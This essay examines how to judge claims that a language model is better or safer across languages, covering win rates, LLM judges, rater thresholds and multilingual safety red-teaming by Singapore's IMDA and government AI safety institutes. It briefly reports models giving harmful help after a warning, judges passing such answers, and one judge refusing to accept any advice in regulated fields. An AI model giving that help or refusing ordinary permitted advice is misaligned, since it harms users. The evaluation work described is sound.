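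The test of Sarvam 105B began with 110 English prompts, 50 for general chat and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding. Sarvam AI had them translated into 22 languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use for messaging. The resulting 4,840 prompts repeat the same 110 questions, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model handles other questions than 4,840 different questions would be. If the 90% figure is an unweighted average across languages, Santali counts as much as Hindi, although Hindi has far more speakers.

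Gemini 3 compared the answers on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and verbosity. An average across these four qualities can hide a weakness in the one that most people care about. For example, a model that won 97% on three qualities and 69% on usefulness would average 90%. Sarvam AI reports a lower figure of 84% for science, mathematics and coding. It gave Gemini English reference answers written by another model, Claude Opus 4, to help it judge correctness, and has published the prompts so that others can repeat the test.

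The result supports only the claim that Gemini 3 usually preferred Sarvam 105B's answers to its rivals' answers on translated English questions. The announcement's text does not name those rivals or mention any human raters. The result is not evidence that people in India prefer the model, and translated prompts leave out many of the questions they would ask. In its documentation, Sarvam AI shortens the claim to "wins 90% of pairwise comparisons" and lists ten Indian languages and English. The 90% also includes comparisons in at least 12 other languages, though a reader could easily take it to describe only the languages listed.

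Human raters and separate results for each language make the claim for Mistral Medium 3 look more solid, but each language probably had very few comparisons. Against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the model won 66.67% of comparisons in English, 71.43% in French, 73.33% in Spanish, 62.50% in German and 64.71% in Arabic. These percentages match the simple fractions 2/3, 5/7, 11/15, 5/8 and 11/17, which would almost never happen in all five languages with hundreds of votes in each. If the Arabic figure is 11 wins out of 17, its 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%. Even 22 wins out of 34, the same percentage, would not exclude a tie.

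Combining the languages narrows the interval. Suppose each of the five languages had about 15 comparisons, with 52 wins out of 77 in total. The interval for the overall win rate would be 56% to 77%, which supports a lead over Llama across the languages combined. It would not show a lead in each language, or that the lead was larger in Spanish than in German.

The choice of opponent also matters. The Decoder describes two charts from Mistral, one comparing Medium 3 with several rivals on coding and the other comparing it with Llama 4 Maverick alone in different areas. On coding, Medium 3 won 82% of comparisons against Llama, but only 40% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 37.5% against DeepSeek 3.1. The language results cover only Llama, the rival it beat most easily on coding, so they are not evidence that Medium 3 was better than Claude or DeepSeek in French or Arabic.

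The Mistral Large 3 announcement defines multilingual conversations as those in languages other than English and Chinese. According to Reworked, the rivals that Mistral says it beat on multilingual prompts include DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, both from Chinese companies. Leaving out Chinese is reasonable for a buyer in Portugal, but it removes the language in which these rivals are probably strongest. Without knowing the judge, the languages or their weights, readers can only conclude that the model did well in a test by its developer. Mistral released the model's successor in October 2026, which Tom's Hardware covers in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

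Some papers report such results more clearly. *BYOL* (2026) gives separate win rates for Chichewa and Māori, names each rival, and identifies GPT-5-chat as the judge. It claims that its larger models beat Google's Gemma 3 27B and match GPT-4o in these two languages. The judge and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, so any bias towards related models would have made GPT-4o harder to match. *The Art of Asking* (2025), a study of training prompts, lists win rates by language and marks those where the difference is not statistically significant. This lets readers check whether an average depends on a few languages.

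### What a claim should state

A claim that a model is better across languages should come with these facts:

1. The exact versions of the model and its rivals, and the dates of the test.
2. Who or what judged. For people, this means their countries, languages, ages and method of recruitment. For an LLM judge, it means the version, the instructions and how well it agreed with local raters in each language.
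3. Every language tested, including any that the headline leaves out, and the dialects and scripts.
4. Where the prompts came from, and whether people wrote them in each language or the developer translated them.
5. The number of prompts, raters and comparisons in each language, and the treatment of ties.
6. The weights, the reason for them, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results.
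7. The win rate and its interval in every language, including those where the model lost.
8. Whether equal weights or the target users' weights would change the leader.
9. What raters meant by "better". Jung and colleagues examined Arena votes on mathematics problems where two LLM judges agreed that one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters picked the right one only 74% of the time, so a higher win rate does not establish that a model is more accurate.

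For the invented models and their 2,000 votes, an accurate announcement would read: "Raters preferred A to B in English, by 58% to 42%. A won 52% of comparisons in Spanish, 45% in Hindi and 42% in Swahili, but we had too few votes in these languages to say which model is ahead. A leads overall if we count every vote equally, but not if we count every language equally."

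## Claiming that a model is safer across languages

A win rate compares two answers, so a rater's general strictness cancels out. Safety claims usually rest instead on the share of a model's answers that raters, or an LLM judge, call harmful. That share depends on how bad an answer has to be before they call it harmful, so two groups can agree about which answers are worse and still report very different shares.

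### What a stricter threshold does to a harm rate

In this invented example, three models each answer the same 100 prompts, and two groups of raters read all 300 answers. The groups agree on how bad each answer is, but the lenient group objects only to clear harm, while the strict group also objects to borderline answers.

| Model | Harmless answers | Borderline | Clearly harmful | Harm rate, lenient group | Harm rate, strict group |
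|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 10 | 8 | 8% | 18% |
| B | 70 | 16 | 14 | 14% | 30% |
| C | 75 | 20 | 5 | 5% | 25% |

Both groups find A safer than B, but the strict group's harm rate for A is more than double the lenient group's. If the lenient group had rated only English answers and the strict group only Hindi ones, A would appear less safe in Hindi. B's developer could also compare B's 14% from the lenient group with A's 18% from the strict group and claim that B is safer.

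A different threshold can also change the order. C is safer than A according to the lenient group but less safe according to the strict one, because C gives fewer clearly harmful answers and more borderline ones. A has a lower harm rate than B at both thresholds, so their order stays the same. To check this in a real test, an evaluator needs raters to choose from at least three levels of harm, because yes-or-no labels don't show which answers are borderline.

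### The same conversations, rated in several countries

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an early attempt to have people in two countries judge the same material. In the larger of its two parts, 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States judged 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. Between 60 and 70 raters judged each conversation for up to 24 kinds of harm. In D3, the set of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, raters from different countries also judged the same items.

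The way an analyst combines a rater's answers can magnify small differences in strictness. In analyzing the smaller, US-only part of DICES, Prabhakaran and colleagues treated a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if the rater chose "unsafe" on any of 16 questions. Under this rule, a rater with a 1% chance of choosing "unsafe" on each question, independently of the others, would call 15% of conversations unsafe, while a rater with a 2% chance would call 28% unsafe.

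The broadest recent analysis is by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They screened 1,062 papers and found only eight safety datasets, including DICES, D3 and PRISM, that recorded raters' demographics and countries. They sorted raters into cultural zones, which are groups of countries where people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey. Their statistical model predicts each rating from the item, the individual rater and the rater's zone.

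Zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. On average, it explained about 5% of the variation between raters, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity together. In six datasets it also improved predictions that already used those traits. So people's zones affect how they rate, but most of the variation is between people in the same zone.

In the basic version of this model, a rater's zone raises or lowers the expected rating of every item by the same amount. This difference in strictness would change every language model's harm rate, but it is not evidence that people in different zones disagree about which language model is safer.

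Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters with one set of cultural values would call them unsafe but they would be labelled safe if culture were ignored. Some of these items may only be borderline, since a stricter group would call more borderline items unsafe even if it ranked all the items by safety in the same order as everyone else. Either way, a rater pool without that group would miss them.

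*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulates evaluations of AI-generated images with the small rater pools that companies often use. It draws five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, applies the same threshold to both averages, and counts the images that only one pool flags. Age made little difference for explicit or violent images. The raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so the simulation compares demographic groups more than countries.

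None of these studies recomputes a ranking of models from each group's safety labels, and neither do the earlier analyses of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues review. A newer study of DICES, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), looks for rules that explain each demographic group's majority labels, but it does not rank models either. DICES cannot be used to rank models because all its conversations are with one chatbot, and D3 contains no model answers. We therefore do not know how often changing the rater group would put a different model first on safety.

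### Singapore's regional red-teaming exercise

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in the answers of four models. The experts wrote prompts as ordinary users would, in English and in a regional language, and flagged answers they found biased. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), an annotator appointed for each country then accepted or rejected the flags on regional-language answers, and staff affiliated with IMDA did the same for the English ones. The organisers wanted the threshold for harm to match each country's expectations.

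| Language of the answers | Flagged answers | Flags that annotators accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

IMDA concludes that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' language skills and other factors may have contributed. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about the models. The percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models gave biased answers, because the total leaves out answers that nobody flagged. Different people also judged the two sets of answers, and the study's design allowed them to use different thresholds. For example, a Korean annotator may recognise a slight against people from Jeolla, a region in the south-west, that someone in Singapore would miss.

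A second exercise, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), does not settle the question because its more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested apps for data leaks instead of stereotypes.

### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

An international network of government AI safety institutes and similar offices tried to apply one standard everywhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the annotation guide. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which traces each institute's role, lists Japan as co-leader of the multilingual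 part. The only contribution it records from the United States is input on the cybersecurity analysis.

Each institute annotated one to three languages. Canada's, for example, took Cantonese and Farsi. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one.

Averaged over languages, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not name the models. Most languages scored below English, by up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. But on privacy, English scored about 14 points below the best other language for one model and about 8 points below for the other.

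The gap between the models is better evidence than the gaps between languages, because the same people judged both models in each language. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. This suggests that the annotators' strictness was not the main cause, but it is hard to rule out with so few annotators per language.

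An LLM judge rated the same answers, and its verdicts differed from people's much more often in some languages than in others:

| Language | Verdicts on which the judge and people differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the average gap between the two models, so a judge whose mistakes favoured one model could have reversed their order. The judge's most common mistake was accepting an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The French figure may partly reflect disagreement over whether an answer was a refusal, since the French institute reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

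When harmful answers are rare, a judge can agree with an annotator most of the time and still miss every harmful answer. In Farsi, the annotator rejected about 27 of 496 answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the annotator about 95% of the time.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) avoids this problem by checking its LLM judges against human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers in each language. The majority vote of several judges matched the human labels about 94% of the time on average across languages, compared with around 50% for labelling every answer harmless. LLM judges can therefore do well at a simple harmful-or-harmless decision, although the average could hide poor agreement in a particular language.

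LLM judges did worse when the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how two agents were tested in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One judge disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people. The agents were only marginally safer in English overall, and in some cases they were less safe in English than in other languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), explains that the institutes used two judges this time to get more reliable evidence about how well judges perform.

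### Prompts written for each country

Translated prompts leave out harms that depend on local institutions. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project that included South Korea's AI safety institute, has a separate set of prompts for each of ten countries. One Korean prompt concerns fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Two native speakers per country selected the final prompts. The main measure is the share of each country's 450 adversarial prompts for which a model gave at least some improper help, so lower is safer.

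| Country | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 63.8% | 78.4% |
| South Korea | 45.3% | 61.8% |
| Germany | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| France | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| Japan | 58.0% | 38.9% |
| United States | 40.4% | 30.4% |
| Average of ten | 47.1% | 43.4% |

Gemini was safer on average and in seven of the ten countries, while GPT-5.4 was safer in the other three. Except in Germany and the United States, the gaps in the table are too large to be chance, even if the three versions of each request count as one prompt.

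Different raters cannot explain the reversals, because one judge, GPT-5.2, scored the answers for all ten countries. However, its accuracy may vary by language, and its scores may be biased towards a newer model from the same company. Choi and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people from seven countries and found that the verdicts matched on 82.9% of the answers to adversarial prompts.

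A model can also have a low harm rate because it is incompetent. Choi and colleagues tested 27 local models and found a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between giving harmful help and giving irrelevant or incoherent replies. Some of these models seemed safe mainly because they failed to deal with the prompt.

The joint test had a related problem in Cantonese. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin, so its Cantonese safety rate mostly reflects its answers in those two languages.

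### LLM judges that are more lenient in some languages

LLM judges differ in strictness even in English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that Anthropic's Haiku, unlike the other judges, rated most answers that gave advice in regulated fields as unsafe. Haiku's explanation was that a language model should not give such advice at all.

A single judge's threshold can also change with the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this using English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and professional translations of the prompts and answers into 22 languages. Eight evaluators scored the worse answers one at a time. Four were language models that gave scores from 1 to 5 (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B), and four were reward models built on Llama,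 Qwen and Gemma. Since the content was the same in every language, a judge with a constant threshold should have given about the same average score in each.

Nearly all the evaluators scored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic high, and English, Italian, French and Spanish low. The four prompted judges gave Hindi answers an average of 3.71, English answers 3.25 and Italian answers 3.20. The reward models gave higher scores to languages with less text online, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share of web pages. These languages are only relatively low in resources, because the study classifies all 23 of its languages as having medium or high resources. It did not test Swahili or Yoruba.

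These differences matter when a developer uses one cut-off score for all languages. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the median score and compared how many answers passed in each language. Among the reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates across languages reached 43 percentage points on a set of difficult chat prompts and 37 on safety prompts. One reward model passed 23% of the English safety answers but 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian.

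The usual check on a judge is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge scores the better of two answers higher. It cannot detect leniency towards a language, because that raises both answers' scores equally. Zhou and colleagues summarise their judges' pairwise accuracy as above 90%, but their detailed results show averages from about 80% to 91% for chat and safety. Their argument does not depend on the higher figure, because the share of answers that passed differed by up to 34 points between languages even where accuracy exceeded 95%.

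Two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on safety prompts, with gaps of 20 and 33 points. Both are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. The gaps also overstate how much harmful material would get through, because some of the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the worse answer to those may be a needless refusal.

**Why the scores rise.** Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators are more generous when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable a model finds the whole text of an answer:

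$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid \text{earlier text})$$

Here t_j is the j-th token of the answer. For one model, the same content was 2.6 times as surprising in Hebrew as in English. Across the 23 languages, average surprise and average score had a rank correlation of 0.81. Measures that do not use token probabilities, such as how much a judge's verdicts varied when it repeated the task, were also higher in languages with higher scores.

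Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task, language still helped to predict scores after the analysis accounted for surprise. If uncertainty raised scores directly, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. They tended to on safety prompts, but on chat prompts three of the four reward models tended to score them lower. The evidence is also only correlational, so something else about less common languages, such as how the reward models were trained, could cause both the uncertainty and the higher scores.

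Subtracting each language's average excess score cut the gap in pass rates from 33 to 12 points on average, and from 37 to 12 on safety prompts. This correction is equivalent to giving each language its own cut-off, so it requires knowing which language a text is in. The remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and some items gain more from translation than others.

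An evaluator should estimate the correction from the same answers in every language, as Zhou and colleagues did. If a model's Thai answers really are more harmful, adjusting their average score to match the English average would hide the problem.

### Why everyday conversations are a weak test of safety

Asking people which of two models is safer would avoid the threshold problem, but they rarely have much to compare in ordinary conversations. In HUMAINE, the British and American study that ranked models by age group, Petrova and colleagues also asked participants which model did better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Participants called 65% of these comparisons a tie, compared with 10% when asked to pick an overall winner.

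Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations: the models may be about equally safe, or the conversations may not have brought up anything unsafe. The second probably explains much of the result, because most conversations (71.5%) were requests for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking.

Frequent ties make a ranking less precise. Suppose model A wins 60% of the comparisons in which people choose a winner, and a tie counts as half a win. With 10% ties, its win rate is 59%, a lead of about 63 Elo points. With 65% ties, its win rate is 53.5%, a lead of only 24 points. Detecting that smaller lead takes about 2.6 times as many comparisons. A win may also have little to do with harm, because the question covered reliability and transparency too. Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it interacted but 12th for trust, ethics and safety, possibly because people doubted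 its facts.

Rare failures are a bigger problem. The study's roughly 24,000 comparisons gave each model about 1,700 conversations on average. If a model gave dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, fewer than two participants on average would see it, and they might not recognise the danger. Petrova and colleagues recommend comparing models in scenarios designed to raise sensitive or high-stakes questions. Rankings from everyday conversations can show which model people trust more, but supporting a claim about safety requires testing the models with prompts that could elicit unsafe answers.

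### Local or common standards of harm

Once an evaluator has suitable prompts, someone has to decide what counts as harm. The network's joint test used a common guide, IMDA set separate thresholds for each country, and Choi and colleagues combined shared and local categories.

The best argument for a common standard is that it makes results comparable. A 10% harm rate in Thai means the same as a 10% harm rate in French only if both sets of annotators applied the same rules. If results were comparable, governments could rely on each other's tests, which is one reason IMDA gives for developing a shared method.

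A common standard can also protect people whom a local majority would not. In one sample prompt from Singapore's exercise, a user doubted whether to keep a colleague employed because she might become pregnant. Where many people share that doubt, local raters might accept an answer that helped to push her out of her job.

One argument for local standards is that outsiders can't see some harms. In Singapore's exercise, a model wrote a scene about three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. It named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif, which Singaporeans would read as Chinese, Indian and Malay names. The participants flagged the scene for matching each vice to an ethnic stereotype, but a rater in Paris would probably have missed the stereotypes.

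Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in the joint test was meant to elicit copyright infringement involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotator for Cantonese applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. The same annotator had to accept an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because the guide allowed such answers if they included a warning. Most of the joint test's prompts were first written in English, so translation carried their assumptions into every other language.

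Local standards have a serious weakness where the law is repressive. If insulting the king is a crime, a model that refuses all criticism of him would count as safer. Choi and colleagues include such laws in a separate test of cultural sensitivity, but that test scores whether a model identifies the risk, and a refusal alone gets no credit. A model could warn a user that a joke might lead to arrest and still help to write it.

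"Local" can also be hard to define. The Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotator judged answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

The best solution is to use both standards and report them separately. Choi and colleagues' adversarial prompts cover 25 types of harm that are the same in every country and 25 that are specific to each one. Evaluators can compare countries on the first set and use the second to find local problems. Averaging the two results would hide the difference. Choi and colleagues also found that models that resisted harmful requests did not always recognize cultural sensitivities, so doing well on one kind of test does not guarantee doing well on another.

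### What a cross-language safety claim should report

Before comparing harm rates between languages, an evaluator should measure how strict each group of annotators is, for example by having every group judge the same few hundred translated answers. Suppose English annotators call 10% of a model's English answers harmful, and Hindi annotators call 16% of its Hindi answers harmful. On the shared answers, the English group calls 20% harmful and the Hindi group calls 30% harmful, so the Hindi group's odds of calling an answer harmful are about 1.7 times as high. Multiplying the odds for the English rate of 10% by 1.7 gives a rate of about 16%, so strictness alone could explain the whole gap.

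A safety claim also needs the basic facts about models, prompts and raters that any cross-language claim needs. In addition, it should report:

1. The definition of harm, the annotation guide, and any changes that individual countries made to it.
2. The harm rate in each language at a strict and a lenient threshold, and whether the order of the models changes between them.
3. Each group of annotators' harm rate on the shared answers.
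4. Results for common and local harms separately, with a breakdown by type of harm.
5. The shares of answers that were refusals, incoherent or in the wrong language. None of these should count as safe without explanation.
6. The role of any LLM. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the survey of 33 papers, separates judging a model's answers from labelling other text. For a judge, the key figure is the share of answers it passed among those that local people called harmful, in each language.
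7. An interval for each harm rate, even when the rate is zero. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 Swahili prompts could still have a true harm rate of about 3%.
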